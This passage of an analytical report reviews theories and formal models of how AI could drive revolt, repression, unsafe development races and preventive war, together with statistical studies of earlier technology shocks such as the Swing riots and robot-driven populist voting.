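The theories make different predictions about a country where AI makes everyone richer but its owners richest of all. The revolution condition implies that the threat of revolt should grow with the owners' share, while Gurr's theory implies that people should stay fairly calm unless they had expected more. A slump that cut everyone's income by a fifth would reverse the predictions, because the owners' share would stay the same but people would have lost income they were used to. Surveys of both income and expectations could help to distinguish between the two theories.

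Historical evidence gives the threat theory some support. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) recounts that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. Their governments may have feared similar revolutions, but the harvests, trade and ideas that neighbouring countries share could also explain the reforms. Acemoglu cites a statistical study by Aidt and Jensen that links extensions of the vote in Europe to revolutionary threats. He judges that the evidence is consistent with the theory but that much remains to be done.

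Acemoglu and other economists found that democracies collect more tax but have little or no effect on inequality. If democracy doesn't reduce inequality, it is less clear why getting the vote would satisfy people who were ready to revolt over inequality. They may value the vote for other reasons, or the extra tax revenue may go mainly to the middle class.

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr compare how governments have responded to workers' anger over automation. Mexico repressed miners who feared for their jobs, while the United States found new ways of compensating miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. Brazil used both approaches in the 1990s. Acemoglu and colleagues' model predicts that governments shift towards repression as automation advances. A highly automated country that kept sharing AI profits while facing a serious threat of revolt would be evidence against this prediction,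 but generous sharing in the early years would not refute it.

Quiet domination is the hardest to test, because an absence of riots could also mean that people are content. But the theory predicts that as a government earned more from AI and less from taxing wages, it would spend less on schools and health and more on surveillance. Strikes should fail more often. Protest should decline even as resentment grew, which surveys could show if people dared to answer honestly. If governments kept investing in people they no longer needed as workers or soldiers, Drago and Laine would have overestimated how far concessions depend on economic need.

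## Models of racing and preventive war

Theorists have modelled two dangers that could follow when competitors fear each other's ability to build frontier AI. The competitors may neglect safety to finish first, or a country may attack a rival before the rival becomes too strong.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team equally. For example, a team that wins with a safety level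 of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If enmity is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

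- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team gains εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = µ/(ne), or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Safety equals the spread of capability divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity. A wide spread makes the race safer because capability usually decides the winner, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions. When the spread is close to zero, the teams abandon precautions.

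If capability ranges from 0 to 1, two teams with enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, their safety level rises to 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1, meaning both teams take every precaution. With five teams at that same enmity, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

A sharing scheme could therefore lower the risk by sharing the prize or raise it by adding competitors. Income from AI, or cheap use of it, makes losing less painful and so lowers enmity. But chips and training that let a country build frontier models may turn it into another competitor. In the formula, the risk depends only on the number of teams multiplied by enmity, so a scheme that adds a third team to a two-team race has to cut enmity by a third to leave the risk unchanged.

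Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The aim is to share discoveries without adding a competitor. Both sides can have reason to keep the deal without outside enforcement. But when the rewards of leading are high, the deal works only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries.

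Some enmity may be too strong for any payment to overcome. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, but real officials might feel that way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

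### What competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 1:

| Race | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
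| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. Even the strongest possible team would choose only 0.5, the same level that every team chose when no team knew even its own capability.

When every team knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap between the top two. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than that gap. This isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety is at or below the gap divided by enmity, so the leader sets its safety at that value. With a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 1, the leader takes hardly any precautions and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

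These results assume that the state with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model races in which luck also matters. A higher score improves a state's odds by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In their main simulation, the threshold is the level of decisiveness at which a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below it, public knowledge is safer because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

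Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In space, where the two countries were close, openness instead intensified the race. The public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up an American programme that he had treated as a low priority. These cases show that both effects are possible, but they do not test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it.

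Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This matters for AI because a company in second place may also be training dangerous models. Each competitor then bears only part of the harm its own carelessness causes. In the example with two teams, enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capability, counting both teams' safety equally would halve the safety level they choose, from 0.5 to 0.25, and raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

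A race can become safer as it gets closer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each side decides when to deploy a technology that it is still learning to make safe. If enmity is moderate, or the country behind is not very capable, that country waits until it has caught up. If enmity is high and the country is only somewhat behind, it deploys a technology it does not yet understand, and the risk falls if it catches up. Helping a rival that is only somewhat behind could therefore make the race safer, but the same help could lead a country far behind to deploy the technology before understanding it, when it would otherwise have waited.

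In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose only once, whereas real companies can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this. In this model, safety knowledge advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. Each firm can race, pause or advance at the same rate as safety knowledge ("pacing").

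Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and by 10% if they kept pace with safety. Both would do better keeping pace with safety if racing carried a risk of disaster above 10% a year. Each firm would still be tempted to pull ahead, so the risk may have to be higher before they hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and keeping pace with safety is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risks, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

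Knowledge helps in this model because a firm can respond to what its rival does. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new AI models for a while before release, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other reacts. AI companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, which is a reason to want inspectors inside the companies. Whether transparency makes a race safer seems to depend largely on whether competitors can still slow down together once they know how close they are.

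### More competitors and a shared catastrophe

More recent work mostly agrees that additional competitors increase the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

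*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for AI companies to race. A company that speeds up improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the added danger because a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' businesses too. Gan compares racing with a rule that sets one speed for every company, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

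Under the common rule, three companies would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered the total hazard by at least 0.25%, the monthly loss from waiting. A racing company would require a reduction of about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points are the loss from waiting, 0.5 come from ignoring the danger to the other two companies, and 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. On these figures, most of the pressure to hurry comes from how the winnings are divided, and a smaller or less contested prize would ease it.

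In Gan's illustration, three racing companies go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, this takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The chance is 53% with two racing companies and 81% with four. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of competition in the model so that three companies would race at that pace. The calculation therefore cannot show that real companies race this hard. Gan reports that the model cannot reproduce the assumed pace if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%.

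In Gan's model, competition can also cancel part of the benefit of a safety rule. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the companies would respond by raising the share they use for research from 50% to 75%. The extra research would speed up development, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%.

Gan finds that if every company published its results immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Partial sharing would not have this effect, because a company that publishes late or keeps some work private still has a lead to defend. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same publications.

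*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the gloomier conclusion that even an enormous danger may not make anybody wait. Suppose a company believes that a rival will deploy dangerous AI anyway, with a 30% chance of catastrophe for everyone. If the company faces that same 30% chance whether it waits or deploys, a greater danger doesn't give it more reason to delay, as it normally would, and its decision depends only on the prize.

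The danger does not cancel out in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a winner who takes more care is less likely to cause a disaster. It also does not cancel out in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm can expect its rival to respond. Much therefore depends on whether a competitor thinks its own restraint would lower the danger, which is easier for one of two leading companies to believe than for one of ten.

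Many arguments for racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than governments suppose and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues add that China's public statements and behavior do not clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) first. If that is right, the United States could provoke a race by preparing for one.

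### Why a declining country may attack

Wars are wasteful, so two countries should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) explained why they may fail to do so. In a commitment problem, a bargain that both sides would prefer to war collapses because one side cannot be trusted to keep it after growing stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell's work as the classic account of how a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

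In a simple example, two countries dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two equal periods. Country A would win a war now with probability 0.6. Country B is growing stronger, perhaps because it is about to have far better AI, and A's probability of winning will fall to 0.1 in the later period. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a war now keeps the prize in both periods.

- If A attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
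- If A keeps the peace, the most B can give it now is the whole prize, worth 1. Later, a war would be worth only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to A, so B will have no need to offer anything. A gets 1.0 at best.

A therefore attacks, although both countries could do better without a war. B can expect only 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting. If A instead received the whole prize now and 0.2 of it later, A would have 1.2 and B would have 0.8. B would promise this, but A knows that B will have no reason to keep the promise. Any later share of at least 0.1 would remove A's reason to attack if B could not take it back.

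A smaller decline does not lead to war. If A's later chance of winning were 0.3, a later war would be worth 0.2 to it, and B would have to offer at least that much. Peace could then bring A 1.2, which is more than the 1.1 it expects from fighting. In this example, A prefers to fight now only if its later chance of winning is below 0.2.

So preventive war comes from a large and rapid loss of power, not from inequality alone. If A had always been weak, with a 0.1 chance of winning in both periods, a war would be worth only 0.1 to it in total, and B could easily match that. Most countries that cannot build frontier AI are in roughly this position. They may have good reasons for resentment but little to gain from attacking the leader. The model applies to the few countries that are strong now and expect AI to make them much weaker.

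Uncertainty and greater losses from fighting would each make war less likely in this example. Suppose A is not sure that B's AI will work, and that if it fails, A's chance of winning stays at 0.6 and A can expect at least 0.5 in the later period. A then attacks only if it is more than 80% sure that the shift in power is coming. If fighting reduced A's payoff by 0.2 or more instead of 0.1, A would gain nothing by attacking even if the shift were certain.

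### Whether the model fits AI

Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to a United States that gets very powerful AI well before anyone else. Foreign governments might fear that the United States would use the AI to destroy them as independent states. They might fear this whether or not it was possible, and even if private companies had built the AI. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go, for example, Chinese military researchers regarded the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

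The United States could promise restraint, but Patell and Guest give two reasons why others might not believe it. The advantage might be so large that an aggressive government would do almost anything to appear peaceful until it was ready. Even a sincere promise binds only the people who make it, and later leaders may want different things. Public promises are often credible because voters punish leaders who break them, but Americans may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it.

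Measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible, even for a government that wanted one, are more promising in theory but the hardest to design. They correspond to the later share that B cannot take back. A share of AI profits does not qualify if the country paying it can stop. Chips located in the weaker country might qualify, but they could also help it join the race.

Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible when adversaries are unsure about American capabilities and intentions. An adversary needs only enough confidence in its safety to make war look worse than waiting. It may also expect to catch up later. The example's 80% threshold has no meaning for real governments, but the example shows why doubt about the future of AI can prevent war.

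In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the case for racing undermines itself, because if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has as much reason to prevent it as the leader has to build it. They think a state can avoid a serious risk of war only if its adversaries do not understand the stakes, do not know about its work, or think they can win the race themselves. The first possibility contradicts the belief that makes states race, and secrecy is probably impossible for a project of this size. That leaves a close race, which the state might lose.

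In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race is dangerous because the leader takes the fewest precautions when it knows that a rival is just behind. Helping a weaker country build frontier AI could therefore make war less likely but carelessness more likely. A wide and stable lead would have the opposite effects, as long as the countries behind accepted their position.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that any of this would end in war between the United States and China. They would make fighting far more destructive than in the example. AI would have to remove that threat to change the calculation, for instance by finding and destroying an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down every missile. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon doubts this would work, because he thinks there could be countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to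 overcome. Even a strike that destroyed 99% of 300 warheads would leave three, enough to destroy three cities.

Past arms races give this doubt some support. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the evidence on arms races and war as mixed, but they cite a study by Susan Sample which found that most arms races are associated with a higher chance of conflict, while nuclear build-ups are not. According to a RAND assessment, a preventive attack over AI is unlikely.

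Governments act on what they believe, though, and AI makes the balance of power hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI systems the way they count aircraft or missiles. A country might also go to war without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers, so both sides could expect to win. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could be especially dangerous. These are reasons to take the possibility of war seriously, but they are little help in estimating how likely it is.

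### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would not try to dominate others through AI because it would expect rivals who feared the project to sabotage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating forms of sabotage, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

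Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases show that fear can lead people to propose attacks that governments don't carry out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists cases where states did act, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Unlike the United States and China today, however, neither Germany nor Iran could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

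The threat can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it. Both conditions are doubtful. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it cannot show whether the computers inside are serving customers or training a dangerous model. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war the policy is supposed to prevent.

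Critics have raised these points. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, while David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, looked for changes that would let the proposal meet the conditions for deterrence. Timing is another problem. In a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, described by Emery-Xu and colleagues, preventive war depends more on how close a country seems to be to finishing a weapon than on whether it is building one. AI progress is harder to estimate than a stock of enriched uranium, so a rival could strike far too early or wait until it was too late.

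If the threat worked, conflict would make AI development more careful, because states would hold back and safety research would have more time. The threat could also have the opposite effect. A government that expected sabotage might move its AI work into secret, fortified sites that outside inspectors could not enter. And if a rival tampered with a model unnoticed, the developers could release a system more dangerous than the one they thought they had tested.

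## Statistical studies of earlier economic shocks

Earlier economic shocks offer evidence on how people behave when they lose income to a new technology. Researchers have studied English farm labourers who lost their winter work to machines, voters in places where factories installed robots or faced Chinese competition, and ethnic groups much poorer or richer than their neighbours.

### Two ways of separating cause from coincidence

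If places with more machines have more riots, the machines may be the cause, or large farms may both buy more machines and employ more badly paid labourers, who would have rioted anyway. A comparison of places could also understate the machines' effect if farmers who feared riots bought no machines. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

Researchers can get round this with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many machines a place has but has no other influence on riots. A lottery for machine subsidies would be ideal. Suppose that, on average, winning villages bought half a machine more than losing villages and had one more riot. If winning could affect riots only through the machines, each extra machine caused two riots on average. Real studies rarely have a lottery, so their conclusions depend heavily on whether the instrument affects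 the outcome in some other way.

A shift-share design estimates how hard a national change hit each place. Researchers multiply each industry's share of local jobs by the national change in that industry, then add up the results. Suppose carmakers nationwide add ten robots per thousand workers and other industries add none. A town with 30% of its jobs in car-making has an exposure of 3, and a town with 2% has an exposure of 0.2. The measure uses national robot adoption instead of local firms' purchases, which local politics might have influenced. Car towns may still differ from other towns in ways that affect how people vote.

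Researchers often combine the two methods. They recalculate exposure with local job shares from decades ago, or with robot purchases in other countries, and use the result as an instrument.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks, helped to cause the Swing riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history. The riots began in Kent in August 1830. Over the next two years, rural workers and craftsmen carried out more than 3,000 acts of arson, looting, machine-breaking and violence against officials.

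Threshing by hand had supplied up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. The machines raised landowners' profits and reduced the labourers' share of income.

Caprettini and Voth used advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and a series of farming surveys to locate machines, then matched them to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. After adjusting for population density, occupations, region and other differences, they found that each additional machine was associated with about 0.35 more riots.

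The study used soil type as an instrumental variable for the number of threshing machines in a parish. British farmers found wheat harder to grow on heavy clay than on lighter soils, and early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat. After similar adjustments, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.033 fewer machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing 0.214 by 0.033 gives about 6.5 more riots for each additional machine.

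This is almost 19 times the ordinary estimate. Part of the gap could arise because some farmers feared riots and bought no machines, which would make the ordinary estimate too low. Poor records could also lower it. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them. Voth and Caprettini give another reason in a 2017 discussion paper with the same title, revised in 2019. Soil made the most difference in the main wheat-growing parishes, which needed many labourers for the harvest but had little other work for them in winter, so a machine may have caused more riots there than elsewhere.

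But 6.5 riots per machine is probably too high as a general figure. The data contain about 600 machines and 3,000 riots, so at that rate the machines would have caused about 3,900 riots, more than took place. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 3 to 10, and at 3 riots each the machines would have caused about 1,800. If the records also include only about one machine in nine, 6.5 riots per recorded machine means about 0.7 per actual machine. The evidence that machines caused riots is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many riots they caused.

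The result also assumes that soil did not affect the riots in any other way. Heavy soil was unrelated to spending on poor relief, population density, the mix of occupations and, most importantly, unrest before 1830. Voth and Caprettini calculate that their result would lose statistical significance only if about three-quarters of soil's effect on riots came through something else. One possibility is the poor harvest of 1830, which may have hurt wheat-growing parishes more than others.

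Machines seem to have caused less unrest where labourers had other ways of making a living. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, where labourers could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers had kept cows or sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these findings suggestive. They had to rely on correlations, because soil was too weak an instrument once they divided the parishes into groups.

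The riots also bear on Apolte's objection that individuals have little reason to join a revolt. Riots were more common in densely populated parishes and near Elham, the village where they began, so people may have joined in when they saw their neighbours rioting. In an LSE blog post on the research, Caprettini and Voth argue that workers can coordinate if their losses are large enough. Having local targets probably helped, since a dozen villagers could destroy the only threshing machine nearby.

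The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. But the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck argue that the riots helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which Earl Grey had defended as a way to prevent revolution.

It is less clear whether the riots affected the technology. The discussion paper reports that they slowed its spread for decades. Parishes at an average distance from a riot later adopted 42% more labour-saving machines than parishes where riots occurred, and had a third more inventors with patents. The published paper does not include this finding, and the December 2019 version of *Rage Against the Machines* had already dropped it from the main text. Neither gives a reason. The journal publishes only short papers, so Caprettini and Voth may have cut the finding for space. But it was not supported by an instrumental variable, and farmers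 near the riots may have bought fewer machines for other reasons. The finding is weak evidence that unrest slows the adoption of a technology, and slower adoption would not necessarily mean more careful development.

### Robots, imports and votes

Unlike English farm labourers in 1830, Americans who lost out to automation could vote. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) investigated whether they used their votes to demand change. It used a shift-share design to estimate how far industrial robots spread through 722 local labour markets between 2011 and 2015, and examined how the Republican share of the two-party vote changed between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections.

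Each extra robot per thousand workers was associated with a rise of 2 percentage points in the Republican share. Adjusting for education, race, manufacturing jobs, Chinese imports and differences between states reduced this to about 0.5 points. An instrument based on local job shares from 1980 gave an estimate of 1.3 points. By that estimate, the Republican share rose by about 0.9 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots than in one at the 25th. An instrument based on robot adoption in ten European countries gave 6.8 points, but this figure means little because the instrument predicted American exposure very poorly after all the adjustments.

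In a close election, even a small effect can decide the result, and several different causes can each seem decisive. Frey and colleagues calculate that if exposure had risen by 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01 points, so Donald Trump would still have won if the effect were slightly smaller. Under the 0.5-point estimate, only Michigan would have switched to Clinton. David Autor and colleagues calculate that Clinton would have won the same three states if growth in Chinese imports had been half as large.

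In Europe, researchers have mostly studied the radical right, meaning nationalist parties that oppose immigration and are hostile to established political institutions. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examined voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each person's exposure to robots, it estimated which jobs they would probably have held before robots spread, given their characteristics and the region's earlier employment. It combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. The study did not use people's current jobs because a former car worker who now drives a taxi would then look unaffected.

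Bocconi University, where Anelli and two colleagues work, reports that people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. That gap is large relative to average support in the sample, which was about 5%. In the Nord region of France in 2002, where exposure was especially unequal, the gap between the most and least exposed people was up to 6.5 points. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation.

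Robots alone are unlikely to explain the radical right's more recent gains. According to *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe*, Alternative for Germany doubled its vote share from 10.4% in 2021 to 20.8% in 2025. Factories adopt robots too gradually to account for such a rapid change.

*Does economic hardship really explain populism?*, a sceptical blog post, examines a meta-analysis of 36 studies of economic insecurity and populism. All 36 found some effect, and a common estimate was that economic insecurity explained about a third of the recent rise in populism. But of the 144 individual estimates in these studies, 96 showed a statistically significant increase in populism, 41 showed no clear effect and seven showed a decrease. For import competition, 28 of 47 estimates showed an increase. The results were more consistent for government spending cuts and for people's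 own sense of hardship, though people can feel worse off even when their incomes have not fallen.

The pooled studies also showed signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results. Correcting for it cut the average correlation from 0.058 to 0.016. The effect of economic insecurity on populism is therefore probably smaller than most of the individual studies suggest. The correlation does not measure shares of votes, so it cannot show how much of the rise in populism economic insecurity explains.

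### Why the losers often turned right

*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) found that exposure to robots did not increase the vote for left-wing parties and may have reduced the vote for the mainstream left. Workers at greater risk from automation might have been expected to vote for the left, because they tend to say in surveys that they want the government to do more to reduce inequality.

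Loss of status may be part of the reason. Anelli and colleagues cite work by the political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, who found that less educated men's sense of their social standing fell between the late 1980s and 2014. People who felt they had low status were more likely to support the radical right. A man who moves from a car plant to a warehouse may miss the respect his old job brought him as much as the pay. Higher benefits replace only the pay, but he can get some of that respect from a party that praises hard work and traditional families.

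Weaker unions may also help explain the turn to the right. Unions used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties, but automation has moved many jobs into services, where fewer workers belong to a union. Stanig suggested this explanation in PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, but the researchers were still collecting the data to test it.

Voters may blame the wrong cause for their losses. In *Misattributed blame?* (2022), the political scientist Nicole Wu analysed a US survey from the 2016 election. Workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and favour limits on immigration, even after Wu adjusted for the usual explanations of these views. Anelli and colleagues describe two supporting studies. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik found that people favoured barriers to imports even when technology or weak demand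 had caused the job losses. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz asked people to choose which workers a company should lay off. Participants chose more immigrants when the reason for the layoffs was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

However, many people recognise the role of technology. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of jobless Americans aged 25 to 54, in which 35% gave technology as a reason they were not working and 32% gave jobs moving overseas. In 2017, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines. But Trump barely mentioned technology in his 2016 campaign. Voters who knew they had lost their jobs to machines could support his promise to bring back factory work, but he offered no plan to limit the use of robots.

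How people vote after an economic shock depends partly on what politicians offer and partly on voters' own identity. Rodrik, in *Populism and the Economics of Globalization*, notes that populism has been mainly left-wing in Latin America and right-wing in Europe. He links the difference to which effects of globalisation people notice most. Immigration makes it easier to mobilise voters around national identity, while trade and foreign investment make it easier to mobilise them around class. In Italy, Caselli and colleagues found that the Five Star Movement, a populist party that was neither clearly left-wing nor clearly right-wing, won over voters hurt by trade who had previously backed the radical right. In the United States, Baccini and Weymouth found that the loss of manufacturing jobs moved white voters towards Trump in 2016 but non-white voters towards the Democrats.

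### Civil war and inequality between groups

Income inequality between individuals is a poor predictor of civil war. Influential studies by James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) and by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2004) found no reliable link between the two. National poverty was a much better predictor. The lack of a link may be partly due to poor data, since many of the countries most prone to civil war have few reliable figures on incomes. Another possible reason is that people with equally low incomes may speak different languages, live far apart and follow different leaders, which makes it hard for them to organise a rebellion.

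Inequality between ethnic groups predicts civil war better than inequality between individuals does. If half the people in a country earn 10 and half earn 30, inequality between individuals is the same whether the high earners come equally from two ethnic groups or all belong to one. But if they all belong to one group, people in the other can see that they are poorer as a group, and they already share a language, leaders and often a region, which help them organise.

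Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch (2011) tested this in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*. They combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of economic output for small areas of land, which gave them the output per person, g, of each group's territory. They compared this with the national average, G, using the formula

[ln(g/G)]².

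The result is zero for a group at the national average and rises as the group becomes richer or poorer. A group with half or twice the average output scores about 0.48.

Cederman and colleagues found that unusually poor and unusually rich groups were both more likely to become involved in civil wars, as were groups excluded from political power. The Chechens, for example, were much poorer than the Russian average, while the Slovenes and Croats were richer than most Yugoslavs and could resent paying for poorer regions. The study measured groups' wealth by economic output, which is an imperfect guide to their income because profits from an oil field may go to people who live elsewhere. It also didn't use an instrumental variable, so something else, such as a long history of discrimination, could have caused both the inequality and the wars.

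### How far the results carry over to AI

The Swing riots are the best evidence that a new technology can cause violence, but they happened in unusual conditions. Caprettini and Voth point out that threshing machines quickly removed the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties, and created no skilled jobs to replace it. More recent technologies have affected fewer people and done so more gradually. AI would be closer to the threshing machine if it took over a large share of office work within a few years. Finding other work could then be even harder than it was in 1830, because AI can affect many office jobs at once. A town or country that depends on call-centre work for foreign clients is probably the closest modern parallel.

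Workers in rich democracies today can vote and usually have some protection against unemployment. They would also gain less by destroying machines. A labourer who broke the local threshing machine might get his winter work back, but a translator who damaged a data centre would not regain her clients, because the AI company could run the same model elsewhere.

The robot studies may be a poor guide to which parties would gain. Robots mostly displaced factory workers without degrees, whereas the workers most exposed to AI tend to be well-paid graduates, many of whom own shares that may rise as AI spreads. Loss of status could still matter, for example to a young lawyer whose firm no longer needs junior staff. But workers may identify the cause of their losses more accurately than they did with robots, since office workers can see AI doing their tasks and the companies that make it are rich and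 famous. By Rodrik's reasoning, that could help left-wing populists more than right-wing ones. Studies of AI's effect on voters can test this more directly.

Shift-share studies could also miss much of AI's effect, because they only compare places with each other. If AI made people equally angry everywhere, a shift-share study would find no effect.

According to Colantone, automation has one advantage over import competition, because the firms that adopt robots are successful and generate money that governments could redistribute. This may be less true of AI when the profits go to a foreign company that the displaced workers' government cannot tax.

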